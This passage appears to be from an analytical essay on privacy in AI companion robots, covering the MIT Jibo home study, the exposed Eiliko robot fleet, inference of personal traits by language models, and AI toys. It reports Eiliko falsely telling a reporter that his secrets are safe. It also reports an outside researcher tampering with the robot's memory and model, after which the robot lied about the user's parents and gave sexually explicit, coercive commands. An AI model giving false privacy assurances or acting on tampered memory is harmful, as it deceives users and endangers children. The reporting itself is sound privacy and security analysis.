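| The participant's preferred name, story and conversation so far | OpenAI's ChatGPT, which composed Jibo's replies |
| Stories and reflections, after the sessions | OpenAI again, to sort the stories by topic and to test GPT-4 |

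Shen, Kim and colleagues say that the system saved a transcript of every utterance in Firebase. Shen, Lee and colleagues say that Firebase held information about the sessions and passed results between devices, while transcripts went to the institution's secure server along with the video and sound. Both accounts could be true if the text passed through Firebase on its way to the server. Participants could hardly have been sure where their transcripts were stored, since even two papers by the people who built the system leave this unclear.

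The laboratory's server protected only the copy stored on it. During the session, what people said also reached two outside companies, whose terms with the laboratory determined what they could keep. At the start of a new session, ChatGPT received the previous conversation too, so that Jibo could bring it up.

Agreeing to "data sharing" could mean letting other researchers have the recordings, letting software suppliers process live speech, or both. Someone might accept a psychologist in another city watching the video but object to a technology company receiving the transcript, or the other way round. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, so a European version of the study that relied on consent would have to ask about each use separately.

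### The case for recording at home

Shen, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings are intimate but argue that research on empathy needs them, because empathy occurs in personal, natural settings. Earlier video collections came largely from television series, films, actors and laboratory sessions. An actor shows what audiences recognise as grief, which may differ a good deal from how grief looks at home. Most of those collections also relied on outsiders to label the emotions and recorded each person only once. The MIT participants rated their own empathy and took part repeatedly, so researchers could connect a person's response to one story with what that person had said weeks before.

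Some participants also benefited. P15, who was too shy to talk easily to people, found it cathartic to bring up old memories of a brother who had died. P33 said Jibo's questions had prompted them to get back in touch with a friend.

This is a good argument for recording at home, although the setting was less natural than it sounds, because a webcam pointed at the participant and the number of conversational turns was fixed. A laboratory study would have had its own drawbacks. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for teaching robots to work alongside people, used ten human operators in a single workspace, which avoids recording anybody's family. The paper lists the restricted variety of people, movements and surroundings as a limitation. That may be tolerable when a robot is learning to hand somebody a box, but in a study of empathy it would remove much of what the researchers wanted to study.

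The argument doesn't establish that other laboratories need the raw footage. That depends on what the footage adds.

### Whether the study needed faces and voices

The dataset paper contains what amounts to a test of data minimisation. The researchers tested how well software could predict participants' empathy ratings, reduced to two categories. They tried four models that could combine words with measurements of the face, such as gaze and muscle movements, and of the voice, such as loudness. They also tried two text-only models: EmpathicStoriesBART, which was trained to match similar stories, and GPT-4, then among OpenAI's most capable models. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

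| Model | Telling a story: words only | Telling a story: words, face and voice | Reflecting: words only | Reflecting: words, face and voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMER | 53.4 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Tensor Fusion Network | 55.1 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 49.4 |
| Early-fusion LSTM | 52.5 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| Late-fusion LSTM | 52.6 | 48.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| EmpathicStoriesBART | 80.7 | – | 73.7 | – |
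| GPT-4 | 82.5 | – | 73.7 | – |

When participants told their own stories, adding face and voice data to the words did not significantly improve accuracy, and all four combined models were less accurate with all three than with words alone. When participants reflected on someone else's story, the extra data helped some models, AMER most of all. But AMER was as accurate with words and voice (68.8 per cent) as with words, voice and face, so the camera wasn't needed even there. The two text-only models were still the most accurate.

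The models' predictions were not very good, though. Always guessing the more common label in the reflection phase would have been right 75.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4. Shen, Kim and colleagues report this figure as a check on the robustness of their results, but it also means that none of the models beat a rule that ignores the participant. GPT-4's predictions were still related to people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.508, where 1 would be a perfect match. The late-fusion LSTM did better, at 0.560, when it had words and video. That result is unreliable because the correlation fell to 0.068 when sound was added, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

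The experiment can't show that video is useless for predicting empathy. In the storytelling phase, the combined models did little better than chance, so they may have been too weak to use any information in the video. They worked from eight-second clips, while GPT-4 was given whole stories. The researchers also reserved only a tenth of the participants, about four people, for the final test. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones interpret video much better.

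Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, tested somewhat newer models on some of the same recordings. They asked 18 models, some with images and some without, to find and explain Jibo's social mistakes. GPT-4o chose the right reason for a mistake 36 per cent of the time from the transcript alone and 39 per cent when it also had images, a difference well within the variation between runs. It identified what had come before a remark by Jibo or the user 66 per cent of the time without images and 64 per cent with them. People scored 63 and 77 per cent on these two tasks, so the models may have been bad at using what the camera recorded.

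Some events don't appear in a transcript. In one recording, the user left the room and Jibo continued a face-recognition exercise with no one there. A robot needs some way to detect that the user has left, but a presence sensor or a camera whose images it discards immediately would be enough.

Researchers can also keep measurements of a face and throw away the footage. *Privacy-Preserving Empathy Detection in Video Interactions* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 42 people listening to a robot tell stories. The dataset's creators had released facial measurements but no video. The study compared models that used frame-by-frame measurements with models that used summaries of a whole session, such as the average and spread of each measurement. On people who were not in the training data, the best frame-by-frame model was right 74.6 per cent of the time and the best summary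 model 73.0 per cent, a difference of two clips out of 122.

Summarising hurt performance more on another measure, the AUC, which reflects how reliably a model ranks more empathetic listeners above less empathetic ones. It fell from 0.827 to 0.669, where 0.5 is chance. The face evidently did carry information in this study, perhaps because listeners say little. Hasan and colleagues warn that frame-by-frame measurements can be enough to reconstruct or identify a face, and that even the summaries are not anonymous. It is not known how much the original video would have added, because its creators withheld it.

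Minimisation is difficult in early research because researchers have to record faces to find out whether they matter. A first study therefore has a reason to collect broadly, but that reason weakens with each later study. A company selling a companion robot has less justification. ChatGPT produced all of Jibo's replies in the story sessions from text, without using the video stored for research, and the participants still described the robot as a good listener.

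### Brothers, visitors and strangers

In interviews after the study, 17 per cent of participants, or about seven people, mentioned concerns about the robot infringing their privacy or security. All the participants had volunteered to have a recording station at home, so a random sample of households would probably be more worried. However, the 17 per cent may include people whose concerns were as mild as those of P13, who was not "actively worried".

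Shen, Lee and colleagues count six dropouts: one left over privacy, one was starting school, and four left because of changes such as a new job or a move. Shen, Kim and colleagues count five, all for reasons unrelated to the study protocol. The two counts would be consistent if the person who left over privacy were the forty-first participant in the dataset, though the difference may just reflect how dropouts were counted. Leaving a study does not automatically delete what it has already recorded, so a consent form should say plainly whether participants who leave can also have their data deleted.

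Other people in the house had less say. P52 experimented with the robot with a brother and felt that it had brought them closer. If the brother spoke during a session, the station recorded him too. Sedenberg and colleagues had foreseen that a home robot may record siblings, relatives and visiting friends who don't know it is collecting data. People in a hospital know roughly what the equipment is for, but a robot in a living room might record a party or a family quarrel.

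Unlike visitors, people mentioned in a participant's story can't see the robot, so they have no warning that it is recording information about them. Personal stories often include other people's private lives, such as a mother's drinking or a friend's divorce. US research rules count a living person as a human subject if researchers obtain identifiable private information about them, so a living brother whose illness comes up in a session arguably qualifies. P15's brother would not, because he had died. Getting consent from everyone a participant might mention is impractical, and it could do harm, since she may be talking to a robot because she can't raise the subject with her family. The story is also hers, so it seems reasonable to let her tell it, provided researchers remove names and identifying details before anyone outside the laboratory gets the transcript.

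Jibo also told participants other people's stories, drawn from a set of 1,568 that researchers had scraped from social media, transcribed from podcasts or gathered from crowdworkers. Many of the people who posted online presumably never imagined a robot reading out a summary of their troubles in someone else's home. To compare two ways of presenting the stories, the researchers had Jibo tell them as its own experiences to 21 of the 40 participants who finished, and credit them to other people for the rest. Participants felt more empathy when Jibo was honest about the source.

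Simple, practical measures could help protect visitors and others in the home. The robot could ask at the start of a session who else is in the room, and a participant could have a button that deletes the last few minutes of the recording. Adults who live in the house could sign their own consent forms.

### Who can obtain the recordings

According to the paper's abstract page, the researchers will "publicly release all video, audio, and text data". Under its ethics statement, however, other researchers will receive the dataset only after approval by an ethics review board, and only for "positive empathy research". MIT's project page, Shen's *EmpathicStories++ Dataset*, repeats the wording about public release. The dataset's web page, also by Shen, Kim and colleagues, has a request form and two e-mail addresses, but lists no conditions of use.

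So the full recordings are not open for anyone to download. In machine learning, a "public" dataset is often one that outsiders may apply for, but a participant could reasonably think the word means open to everyone. The restriction to positive research is also hard to enforce without a definition of "positive". For example, software that predicts which stories will move a particular person could help a counsellor, but it would be just as useful to a fundraiser.

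The same research group has stricter terms for another dataset, which contains recordings of 34 parents reading with their young children. MIT Media Lab's *Dyadic Affect in Multimodal Interaction* requires applicants to send a certificate of ethics training and a data use agreement signed by the lead researcher and every student who will use the material. The agreement has an expiry date, and access is limited to academic, non-profit or research purposes.

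Some of the home recordings have since become available in a second dataset. Lee and colleagues combined material from EmpathicStories++ with two earlier studies of Jibo, under a newly approved ethics protocol, and three research assistants labelled the robot's successes and mistakes. Before sharing the dataset, the team filtered identifying information out of the transcripts and used an image-generating model to replace participants' faces while preserving their gaze and expressions. They also reduced the video to one frame a second, though they plan to release a version with fifteen. Users must apply for access, and the MIT Personal Robots Group lists the dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models.

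This is a fairly careful example of secondary use. It had a worthwhile purpose, since it exposed what the robots did badly, and it was possible only because the laboratory had kept the video. But even with the speaker's face replaced, a sister who watched the clip might recognise the speaker from a single anecdote about their childhood.

Other researchers don't publish their data. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), a German study, cites its elderly participants' privacy as the reason, and offers its datasets on reasonable request. That leaves one researcher to judge each request, but it also means somebody knows where every copy is.

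### Withdrawing once copies exist

As long as a single laboratory holds the recordings, a participant who changes her mind can ask it to delete them. *HUI360* (2026) describes how researchers handled objections to recordings that a robot made in a workplace. They told employees about the recording by e-mail, put up posters near the robot and removed people who objected. To find those people, they ran face-recognition software over the recordings and checked the matches by hand. Honouring one person's objection therefore required a biometric search of footage containing many others. This may well have been the only practical method, but researchers who asked people first would need it less often.

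Once other laboratories have copies of the recordings, deleting every copy depends on their cooperation. Where the GDPR applies, Article 19 requires an organisation that erases someone's data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A laboratory that released files without recording who took them could not notify anyone. Requiring laboratories to apply for access creates a record of who to notify. Article 17 also lets researchers refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair their research.

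Along with the video, Shen, Kim and colleagues supply facial measurements, body poses and features of the voice. Other teams may add labels or train models, and deleting a person's data from a model is even harder. For *MEMORA* (2026), for example, researchers used a public collection of videos from people's kitchens to build robot memories specific to individual participants. They note that the participants had consented to the original recordings and that the memories contain no information that wasn't already in the videos. That is true, but a searchable account of one person's habits is much more revealing in practice than hours of kitchen video. For real products, the researchers recommend explicit consent that covers such later uses, and a way for each person to inspect and delete what the robot remembers.

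Consent forms for shared datasets should therefore tell participants the date after which the researchers can no longer guarantee deletion. Waiting a few weeks between the last session and the first release would give participants time to reconsider what they had said, and perhaps to watch some of the recordings. Agreements that expire, like the one for the parent-and-child recordings, would help those who change their minds later. When a laboratory applied to renew, MIT could require it to delete the withdrawn sessions and anything computed from them, and refuse to renew if it didn't.

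## Eiliko: profiles built from conversations and left exposed

The MIT laboratory recorded 41 participants under an ethics board's supervision. Energize Lab, which sells small companion robots, stored conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently all those in active use. In October 2026 The Verge reported that a security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could read these conversations.

Eiliko is a smaller successor to Energize Lab's desktop robot Eilik. Notebookcheck's *Eiliko* describes a companion that sits on a desk or clips onto a bag, chats over Wi-Fi and reacts to touch, voice and its owner's mood. The company raised money for it on Kickstarter.

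### What Azdoufal could read

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots*, a summary of the investigation, reports 13 million conversations, or about 190 per robot. The largest share of the data came from the United States, and more than 31,000 of the profiles belonged to children.

The service also analysed the conversations and compiled a profile of each user, with names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. According to Azdoufal, it kept these profiles alongside email and IP addresses. An IP address identifies an internet connection and often reveals roughly where it is.

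One profile described Lucy, a 52-year-old customer service worker, as "kind, empathetic, hardworking". It added that she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". Lucy may have told her robot that she felt isolated, or software may have inferred it from other things she said. Either way, a fraudster who read the profile would learn that she was lonely, that she might not ask her family for advice, and where to write to her.

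The conversations were also searchable. When Azdoufal searched for "suicide", he found passages where users asked about death. Reading all 13 million conversations at one a minute would take nearly 25 years without a break, so the volume would normally give each user some protection. Search removes that protection, and the first users exposed may be those with the most to lose.

Short sound recordings and photographs of children were stored at publicly accessible web addresses, and some of the images were unencrypted. One of Eiliko's larger sibling robots has a camera. Most of the recordings TechSpot describes were brief commands to the robots, but a longer one had a baby crying in the background.

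### "Your secrets are safe with me"

The Verge also checked whether Azdoufal could read new conversations. A reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Azdoufal had a complete transcript within minutes, so he was not working from an old copy of the database.

In Greece, LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names the reporter as Sean Hollister and opens with him asking the robot whether it ever told anyone else what he told it. Eiliko replied, "Your secrets are safe with me."

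A language model produces that sort of sentence because a friend would say it. Unless the developer supplies the facts, the model has no information about who can read the company's servers. But the owner hears an assurance from the product she bought, just as she is deciding whether to continue. Energize Lab could have prevented this by giving the robot a fixed, accurate answer to questions about privacy. The company had evidently done something similar for other topics, since Eiliko warned the reporter against getting into a stranger's car and avoided a question about vaccines and autism.

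Azdoufal could also change what the robot remembered and how its language model responded. After he did, Eiliko addressed Hollister as Martha, told him a car crash had killed his parents, and insisted that the Earth is flat. When Hollister cited a teacher, the robot replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to every robot in the fleet at once.

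Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, keeping outsiders from reading data, from integrity, keeping them from changing it. Reports of data leaks mostly concern confidentiality. With a companion robot, a failure of integrity could be worse, because a child who has talked to the same robot every evening for months may believe what it tells her about her parents. Such a failure also makes the records less reliable as evidence, since a parent or a court reading a stored profile couldn't be certain that the words in it came from the child.

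### The company's response and two similar cases

When TechSpot reported the story on 17 October, Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data, so owners still did not know whether someone with worse intentions had read their conversations before Azdoufal did.

The GDPR would require the company to disclose more if any of its customers live in the EU, because Article 3 covers foreign companies that offer goods or services there. Article 33 requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected as well. The regulation's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access, even by a well-meaning researcher. The company would find it hard to argue that exposing children's profiles and conversations about death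 carried little risk.

Another toy company, Bondu, reacted faster to a similar discovery. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* summarises a WIRED report that outsiders could read more than 50,000 conversations between children and Bondu's stuffed animals, along with names, birth dates and family details. Bondu shut down the exposed web console soon after researchers alerted it, and said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone else. That assurance is only as reliable as the company's records of who visited the console.

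In February 2026, two US senators wrote to Miko, which makes a robot for children aged five to ten. Their letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office, said their staff had tested a Miko 3 and found that what seemed to be all of its spoken replies since December 2025 were publicly accessible. The files held only the robot's half of each conversation, but 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) reported that they often contained the child's name and details of the conversation. A reply such as "I'm sorry your mum and dad were shouting, Ella" would reveal nearly as much as Ella's own words.

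### Collecting, inferring and failing to secure

Better security would have kept Azdoufal out of Energize Lab's database, but it wouldn't have made everything in the database acceptable to store. The company's staff, its suppliers, a future buyer and police with a warrant could all still get authorized access.

It is wrong for the company to keep more data than the robot needs, even if the data is never exposed. Once Eiliko has obeyed a command to dance, the owner has no further use for a recording of the command. A company might want some recordings to improve its speech recognition, but it could ask volunteers for those. Deleting the rest promptly also limits what can be stolen when security fails. This matters especially for bystanders such as the baby, whose family may never have thought about what else the robot was picking up.

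Eiliko can store conversations on servers in China, and the GDPR restricts transfers to countries whose laws don't protect personal data to a similar standard. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly over transfers of Europeans' data to China. Encryption doesn't protect conversations from a government that can order the company holding the key to hand them over.

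Inference adds information the user never provided. Lucy would presumably expect her robot to remember her name and her job. She is much less likely to have expected a written assessment of her relations with her family, and she had no say in whether it was fair. A profile also condenses the record. A stranger would need about three hours to read 190 conversations at a minute each, but could learn Lucy's weak points from her profile in a few seconds.

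Failing to secure the data exposes both the recordings and the profile to outsiders. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk, so a company that draws intimate conclusions about its users has a greater duty to protect them.

A robot needs memory to be a good companion, but this only justifies keeping a profile of what its owner would want it to bring up again. Someone going through a divorce may want her robot to know about it, but would be surprised to find a note on her capacity for trust. Letting owners inspect and delete entries, as *MEMORA* recommends for robot memories, would settle many such cases.

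### How a conversation becomes a profile

Products differ, but after a conversation ends, a service that builds profiles with a language model probably sends the transcript to the model with instructions to fill in a form, with fields such as age, occupation, relationships and personality. The service would then merge the completed form with the data it already has.

Errors can enter the profile at every step. The microphone may pick up a visitor or the television, and the transcript may attribute their words to the owner. If a child playing pretend says she is a pirate with eleven brothers, the profile may record the brothers as real. A model told to fill in a personality field will usually write something, even after a conversation about the weather, unless the instructions allow it to leave the field blank. Entries can also become outdated. "Currently feels isolated" may have been true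 one evening in March, but it stays in the profile until something replaces it.

How often such profiles are right depends heavily on what the software is trying to infer.

### What text gives away

Language models are good at working out facts about people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave several models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with a correct first guess about 85 per cent of the time and a correct answer among its top three guesses about 95 per cent. The researchers estimated that using it cost a hundredth as much as using human investigators.

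The writers often didn't realise they were giving clues. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The researchers also used a commercial anonymising tool to remove names and places from the comments, but GPT-4 still inferred many of the attributes from what was left.

The 85 per cent figure measures how often a model's answers matched those that people had worked out by reading the Reddit profiles. The researchers didn't ask the users themselves, and they scored the models only on attributes that the readers felt reasonably sure of. The test therefore shows that a model can do what a diligent investigator can do, cheaply and for everyone at once. It doesn't show that a model is right 85 per cent of the time about people who give little away, though owners who talk to a robot 190 times probably give away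 a lot.

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe and colleagues, 2024) later extended the result to pictures. Models could infer personal attributes from photographs people had posted online with up to 77.6 per cent accuracy, even though most of the pictures didn't show the person. A robot's camera captures the same kind of background, such as the furniture, the bookshelf and the view from the window. More capable models did better in the tests, so current ones, which are far stronger, probably exceed that figure.

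Personality is harder to infer than location. For *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had people chat with a GPT-4 chatbot and compared its judgements with their answers to a personality questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.443 when the chatbot steered the conversation towards revealing topics, but 0.218 when it put more emphasis on chatting naturally. Squared, these correlations mean the judgements captured about 20 per cent and 5 per cent of the differences between people.

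Participants didn't enjoy the probing conversation any less, so users might object to it no more than people did to the sympathetic data-seeking chatbots described earlier.

On this evidence, Lucy's age and job are probably right, but her character sketch is much less certain, though she might well agree with it. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what he said were individual personality assessments and asked them to rate the accuracy from 0 to 5. The average rating was about 4.3, although every student had received the same text, much of it from an astrology book. Most people would likewise accept "kind, empathetic, hardworking" as a description of themselves. A company that tests its profiles by asking users whether they recognise themselves will therefore overestimate how accurate the profiles are.

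### Illness in the voice

Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, with longer pauses and less variation in pitch. Software can measure all of these, and companies have tried to turn the measurements into a medical test. In one of the larger evaluations, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool that needs only about 25 seconds of speech by comparing its output with a standard depression questionnaire (*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression*).

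The tool detected 71.3 per cent of the people whose questionnaires suggested moderate or severe depression (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 73.5 per cent of the others (its specificity). Those results might be good enough to suggest who should see a doctor, who would then check them, but a robot company may have no doctor to do this.

Voice tests can also look better than they are. During the pandemic, several research teams reported that software could recognise Covid-19 from the sound of a cough or a voice. Coppock and colleagues (2024) tested this on recordings from 67,842 people in Britain in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers*. The software initially achieved an AUC of 0.846, where 0.5 is chance, but this fell to 0.619 when the researchers compared infected people with uninfected people who had similar symptoms.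 Much of the software's apparent success came from detecting who felt ill, which the researchers could have found out more simply by asking.

A company analysing its robots' recordings could make the same mistake without noticing. If the depressed people in its training data mostly live in small flats with an echo, its software may learn to detect the echo instead of depression.

### Feelings in the face

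Emotion-reading software usually assumes that each emotion has its own facial expression, so that a scowl means anger and a pout means sadness. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, who started with differing views, spent over two years reviewing the evidence for this. Their *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) reports that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But in the studies they reviewed, angry people scowled only about 30 per cent of the time, and people also scowled when they were concentrating or had a stomach ache. Software that reads every scowl as anger will therefore miss most anger and sometimes mistake other states for it.

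In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later pooled the studies that had measured both people's emotions and their facial expressions. The full predicted expression appeared in about 13 per cent of cases, rising to 23 per cent when partial expressions were counted.

Facial movements clearly aren't random, though. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to accompany particular occasions, such as weddings or fireworks, in much the same way across most of the world. But the researchers didn't ask anyone how they felt, so the study gives limited support to a robot that labels a single face at a kitchen table.

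Better software can only partly fix this. A newer model may predict more accurately how a human observer would describe a face, but if most angry people aren't scowling, a model that looks for scowls will miss them. Context helps more. A robot that has heard someone say "My sister died last month" has better evidence of sadness than any measurement of the mouth could provide, and little need for a camera.

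### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the condition is uncommon. Suppose a robot company screens 1,000 owners for depression by analysing their voices. Assume 10 per cent of them are depressed and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent, somewhat better than the tool Mazur and colleagues evaluated.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
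|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test flags 260 people, of whom 80 are depressed, so about 31 per cent of its positive results are correct. The company could still advertise it as 80 per cent accurate, because it classifies 800 of the 1,000 owners correctly. Only 23 per cent of the positive results would be correct with the sensitivity and specificity that Mazur and colleagues measured.

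The share depends on who owns the robots. If 40 per cent of the owners were depressed, which is conceivable for a product sold to isolated people, about 73 per cent of the positive results from the same 80 per cent test would be correct. A company can't know which figure applies to its customers without an independent check, such as clinical interviews with a sample of them.

Repetition makes things worse, because a robot can test its owner every day. If each test were independent, a person who was not depressed would have only about an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten tests without a flag (0.8¹⁰). In reality the errors would not be independent, since someone with a naturally flat voice would be flagged repeatedly while others never were. But profiles that keep every flag and omit the clear results will label more and more healthy people as ill.

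### Right and wrong guesses do different harm

Someone may have hidden her depression from her employer, or her sexuality from her parents. If the software infers it correctly, she loses control over who knows as soon as a stranger reads the profile. Correcting the record can't help her, because the record is accurate. The company can protect her only by not drawing the conclusion, or by deleting it before anyone else sees it. Experimenters have begun to test directly how much such knowledge would help someone manipulate a person.

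When the software is wrong, other people may treat the user as someone she isn't. A care service might send someone to check on a woman who was merely tired, or a parent might confront a son over a joke. Such mistakes could easily happen. The search for "suicide" returned passages in which users asked about death, but a child may ask about death often because his grandfather has just died. To correct a mistake, the user has to know about it, and she may then have to reveal the truth to disprove the guess.

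Making the system more accurate is therefore a reasonable response to someone the company misjudged, but it would make things worse for a person with a secret.

The GDPR deals better with mistakes. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected. But a statement such as "has difficulty trusting family members" is hard to disprove. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people much less control over conclusions about them than over the data they supply. They proposed that before drawing a high-risk inference, a company should have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant to the decision at hand, and that the method is reliable. A profile of Lucy's trust in her family would probably fail the relevance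 test, even if it were accurate.

There is a serious argument for some of these inferences. A robot that recognises when its owner is talking about killing herself can urge her to get help and give her a number to call, and it would be hard to defend a maker that chose not to look for the signs. A false alarm might only mean an unnecessary question, while a missed warning sign could lead to her death. But the robot has to recognise the danger during the conversation, which doesn't require a permanent, searchable record of everyone who has mentioned death.

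### What Amazon now requires of AI toys

American retailers have begun to restrict some of these products. On 23 November 2026, children's groups including Fairplay, with more than 150 other organisations and experts, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling toys with AI chatbots. By 2 December, Amazon was removing AI toys from brands it had not approved (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*). The company says brands must now get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements.

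Amazon's statement doesn't specify the privacy requirements. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Fairplay said it was unclear how the company would approve toys in future and called for a transparent process. Until Amazon publishes its rules, parents can't tell whether approval means someone has tested a toy's servers or only that the manufacturer has filled in a form. Walmart says it blocks AI-powered and internet-connected toys that don't meet its certification requirements. According to Fairplay, eBay had not followed Amazon.

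Amazon came under pressure mostly because of what toys say to children. In tests by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, some toys gave dangerous advice or sexually explicit information. The group also raised privacy concerns after one toy took photographs even though the tester had turned on a setting meant to prevent it. R.J. Cross, who directs the group's work on children's online lives, told Giella that a toy's recordings may go to its manufacturer, the AI company behind it and then other companies, so parents don't really know where the data end up.

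A robot's good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to how well its maker looks after data. Miko says that the same PIRG report named it as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails, and it holds a certificate for compliance with US children's privacy rules. Yet in February the senators' staff were able to download its robots' replies. Fairplay says Miko's toys were among those Amazon removed.

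Fairplay's list of removed brands also includes Curio, Ropet and Alilo, but not Energize Lab, though the list may be incomplete. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale, and a rule for children's toys doesn't protect a 52-year-old like Lucy. Such a rule may also tempt manufacturers to relabel toys as desk companions, and Eiliko is already more or less a desk companion. State laws about to take effect also depend on the intended user's age. From January 2027, California will ban some companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16, and from late February, New York will ban some intended for children of 12 and under.

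A retailer's approval is also limited because it comes before the sale, and most of the recording happens afterwards. A manufacturer can change what its robots collect with a software update, and removing a toy from a website doesn't delete the conversations it has already sent to a server. To protect the data, Amazon could require manufacturers to state how long they keep recordings and who receives them, pay for regular independent security tests, and let its own staff buy a robot, talk to it, ask for the data to be deleted and check that it is gone.

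## Robots supplied by employers and care services

A robot offered by an employer or caseworker is harder to refuse than an AI toy in a shop, because the organisation offering it also has a say over the recipient's pay or hours of home help. The organisation may have good reasons for offering the robot, but it may also want to know what people tell the robot.

### Coaching at the office

Researchers from Cambridge have twice tested robotic wellbeing coaches in the offices of Cambridge Consultants, a technology company. *Robotic Mental Well-being Coaches for the Workplace* (2023) describes the first trial, in which 26 employees did one exercise a week for four weeks with either QT, a childlike humanoid about 90 centimetres tall, or Misty, a toy-like robot 36 centimetres tall. The robot asked each person to recall a good experience or something they were grateful for, then asked scripted follow-up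 questions. People felt more connected to Misty, perhaps because they expected less of it. The University of Cambridge reported that they found the exercises helpful, but the researchers later acknowledged that the employees' mental wellbeing had not improved significantly.

*VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) describes a second trial, with a QT robot that could respond to what people said. Seventeen employees, all unpaid volunteers, talked to it in a company meeting room for about ten minutes a week over four weeks. This time, their scores on a wellbeing questionnaire rose significantly. Because they all used the same robot, the trial can't separate the robot's effect from the effects of the exercises or a weekly break from work.

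The conversational robot needed far more data. Software used the camera to estimate how positive or negative the employee's face looked, and other software measured the voice. Google's speech recognition produced a transcript, and ChatGPT wrote the robot's replies. Two cameras recorded each session, while two researchers monitored the study from another meeting room. The employees had given informed consent, and a university ethics committee had approved the forms.

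At least one use of the camera seems to have added little. QT had a detector for awkward moments, such as the robot interrupting someone. In tests, the best version that used only sound was right about 78 per cent of the problems it flagged, and it caught 73 per cent of all problems. Adding facial data raised the share of correct flags to 81 per cent but cut the share of problems caught to 53 per cent. Spitale and colleagues chose the combined version because false alarms can spoil a coaching session, but a gain of three points is well within the variation between test runs. During the four weeks, the detector found no awkward moments. Either the sessions went smoothly or it missed the problems, as it had missed nearly half of them in testing.

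Twenty-five people had volunteered, but the researchers turned away eight whose questionnaires suggested more than mild anxiety or depression, to avoid putting vulnerable people at risk. The precaution was reasonable, but it excluded the employees with the most to lose if their employer learned what they had said. In an office, colleagues who know the entry rule can also guess why someone who signed up never went into the meeting room.

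### What people feared from an employer's robot

For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held three workshops on the ethics of such coaches with 22 people: six visitors to a science festival, twelve attendees at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics from a group interested in the history and philosophy of science. The participants tried a robot or watched a video of one, filled in a worksheet on ethical issues and talked about it.

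The four academics indicated that they would not use the robot if their employer had access to the data. They also worried that an employer might require staff to use one to earn a "gold standard" for wellbeing, and that staff would then have to "perform a type of wellness". The robot was also described in the discussion as a potential "type of silencing strategy". They suggested they might feel differently about a robot owned by a healthcare provider.

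Four academics imagining the situation can't show how common this fear is, but it could plausibly come true. An employee might be exhausted because her team has lost two people. If she tells the robot she is coping, her employer can take that as evidence that nothing needs to change, and if she says she isn't, there is a record of it. An employer who wants to help should therefore not want access, since employees who know the boss is listening will tailor their answers to the boss. Even team averages can reveal individual answers when the team has five members.

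On the advice of their ethics committee, the researchers didn't ask the festival visitors for demographic details. They also chose not to record the workshops, so that people could join in without feeling observed, and worked from the worksheets and their own notes instead. As a result, nobody can check the notes against what people said. That seems a reasonable trade-off in a study meant to find out what people worry about, rather than how many of them worry.

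Axelsson and colleagues noticed that people often asked who owned the robot when they meant who owned the data. An employee could easily assume that because her employer owns the robot in a meeting room, only her employer receives what she says, when a transcript has already gone to Google and OpenAI.

### ElliQ, a companion that the state may pay for

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a talking robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. Unlike most smart speakers, it starts conversations. It may ask how someone slept, suggest stretching or remind them to take their pills. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, gives the price as $250 to start and at least $40 a month after that, but many people get it free through public agencies.

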